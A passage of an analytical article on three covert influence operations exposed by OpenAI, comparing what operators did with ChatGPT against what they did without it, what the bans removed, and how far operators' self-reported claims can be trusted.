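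OpenAI says ChatGPT wrote neither the articles nor the index reports. The operators used it to write posts promoting the website on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, and replies to real Substack users that usually ended by asking them to follow the institute. One operator also wrote German posts for "Lahme Ente" ("lame duck"), a Telegram channel that criticised Ukraine and the German government. Another made logos for a dozen Telegram channels and repeatedly asked for Russian summaries of the channels' activity.

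The operators told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic signs that they were Russian, but an article on the website referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". Germans call this alliance of parties the "traffic-light coalition", and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages. OpenAI thinks the operators had machine-translated the text. ChatGPT would probably have got the name right, so for this operation a good hosted model offered some protection against exposure by outsiders, but using it also let OpenAI see the work.

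OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of Category Three. Typical posts drew few views, though the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. A few people in Israel seem to have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions. OpenAI could not tell how they were connected to the operators in Russia, so they may have been as unaware as the researchers in Latin America.

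### What the model did and what people did

The division of work was different in each operation.

| Operation | Work with ChatGPT | Work without it, or with no known use of it | Main route to an audience | Breakout Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Clark | Internal reports, translation, staffing questions, some forged documents and audio scripts | Hiring and paying researchers, most of the centre's research | Schools, the press, a Polish politician | Five |
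| Bogus Bylines | Polishing articles, pitches to editors, batches of comments, internal reports | Building relationships with outlets, running the personas' social media accounts | Editors at small and medium-sized outlets | Four for articles, Two for comments |
| International Burke Institute | Promotional posts, replies, channel logos, summaries of activity | Copied articles, index reports, the website, conference appearances | Telegram channels | Low Three |

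OpenAI can rule out only the use of its own models, so another company's AI may have done some of the work in the third column. The "Svetofor" article almost certainly involved translation software.

Dark Clark used ChatGPT least for public content of these three operations, and it spread furthest. It also had paid staff and more elaborate hoaxes, so its reach doesn't show that AI-written content held the others back. But the result is consistent with the view Nimmo gave in 2024, in KQED's *OpenAI Thwarts Influence Operations by Russia, China and Israel*, that AI helped operators with volume and translation but didn't solve their main problem, getting content to people in a credible way. A newspaper editor or a government office can unknowingly solve that problem for them.

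Of the 30 covert influence operations OpenAI has exposed in two and a half years, those that got content into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts, according to Bot Mutiny. This is partly circular if OpenAI measures reach with the Breakout Scale, which rates operations higher when they get media coverage. Audience figures would be a better test, but outlets rarely publish them for single articles.

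### What the bans removed

The ban mostly deprived Dark Clark of help with office work. Suppose five operators each spent three hours a week on reports, and ChatGPT cut that to one. Without it, the team would spend ten more hours a week on reports, but almost any current model could save most of that time. The operators would still have their money, contacts and knowledge of Latin American politics.

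Bogus Bylines lost more, because its articles depended on good English. But a competing model could polish an article about as well, and operators do move between companies. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an influence operation Anthropic had recently exposed was linked to "A2Z", an actor OpenAI had disrupted a year earlier.

The IBI operators needed only short promotional posts, which people can write without AI. The website was still online after the ban, and the institute rejected the claim that it wasn't a legitimate think tank. Someone also corrected the byline on the migration article to name Kate Hooper, one of its real authors, so in this case publicity helped the site look slightly more credible.

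Publicity probably hurt the other two operations more than losing ChatGPT did. Editors can now search for the seven invented journalists, and Middle East Monitor has removed author pages for four of them that took months to build. The Social Research Center's employees can find out who was paying them. Some might stay, but the centre will have trouble recruiting researchers who look up its name. OpenAI also gave information on both operations to the authorities, who, unlike OpenAI, may be able to trace the salary payments.

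These losses happen only if somebody acts. Daily Kos's rules forbid pretending to be someone else, but Hoskins's posts were still on the site when NPR published its story.

### How far to trust an operator's own report

The internal reports linked a school assembly in Lima and an institute that studied Indian migrants to the same team. Few people would otherwise have had a reason to connect the two. The reports also gave OpenAI a list of claims to check, including some about campaigns that nobody had publicly attributed to Russia.

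OpenAI found, however, that the operators had also taken credit for events they had nothing to do with. According to BlackSeaNews, they asked ChatGPT to find real incidents they could pass off as their own work. An investigator who believed every report might blame Russia for events it didn't cause.

Dark Clark's operators took credit for a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs, and for anti-Milei graffiti in Buenos Aires. Researchers had already linked both to Politology, the group that answers to Russia's foreign intelligence service. It is unclear whether the operators worked with Politology or had read about its activities and claimed them as their own.

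The operators also asked ChatGPT repeatedly about Politology and the Wagner Group. They may have belonged to Politology and wanted to know what the public had learned about it, but a rival contractor would have been just as curious. OpenAI noted the possible connection without attributing Dark Clark to Politology, but BlackSeaNews presents the attribution as settled.

A claim is more credible when someone outside the operation left evidence of it. The local press reported the Peruvian school event, for example, and the forged email explains why a school in Lima would honour Bandera. A claim about graffiti lacks such support, since anyone could photograph a wall and say their team had painted it.

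### Whether operators will stop pasting in their reports

Linvill described Dark Clark's operators as "underlings" looking for a shortcut that "helped get them caught". OpenAI makes a similar argument about the Burke Institute, where an investigation of AI-written social media posts led to the website and the Telegram channels. In both cases, a fairly minor use of ChatGPT exposed work done without it.

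OpenAI's reports leave out teams that never used its models, so this doesn't show that using a hosted model makes operators easier to catch on average. To estimate the added risk of being caught, researchers would need a set of operations discovered in other ways, such as through leaks or by social media companies, and would have to count how many had used hosted models without the models' developers noticing.

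Operators can also learn from being exposed. OpenAI reported in October 2025 on "Stop News", a Russian operation with an outlet called Newstop Africa. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, had found that the operation's use of AI-generated images fell drastically after Meta and OpenAI exposed it. But the operators kept using ChatGPT for text and video scripts, so they seem to have cut back only on the AI use that people outside OpenAI could see.

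Dark Clark is better evidence that operators are slow to learn the lesson. In February 2026, OpenAI described how a Chinese police user had pasted in reports on secret operations, and news organisations covered the case widely. The forged email to Peru's schools dates from May, so the Russian operators were still using ChatGPT to report on their work at least three months later. The Iranian operators also used it to draft internal reports.

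Their incentives may explain this better than ignorance does. The person who writes the report saves an hour, while the whole organisation bears the risk of exposure. Employees who exaggerate their results also have a reason not to tell their managers how they write their reports. A manager could forbid hosted models, but would have to notice when staff ignored the rule.

If managers enforced such a rule, operators would give up very little, because a small model on an office computer can tidy up a memo well. Developers could therefore lose this source of evidence much faster than operators would lose any capability.

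Keeping quiet would preserve the source for longer, but the fronts would keep working. Researchers in Latin America would still take instructions from Mia Clark, and editors would still receive emails from journalists who don't exist. OpenAI could publish with less damage to the source by naming the fronts and their false stories while saying less about what the operators typed. That would be easier for Bogus Bylines, whose articles anyone can find, than for Dark Clark, where the operators' own reports are much of the evidence that the school emails and the research centre belonged to one operation.
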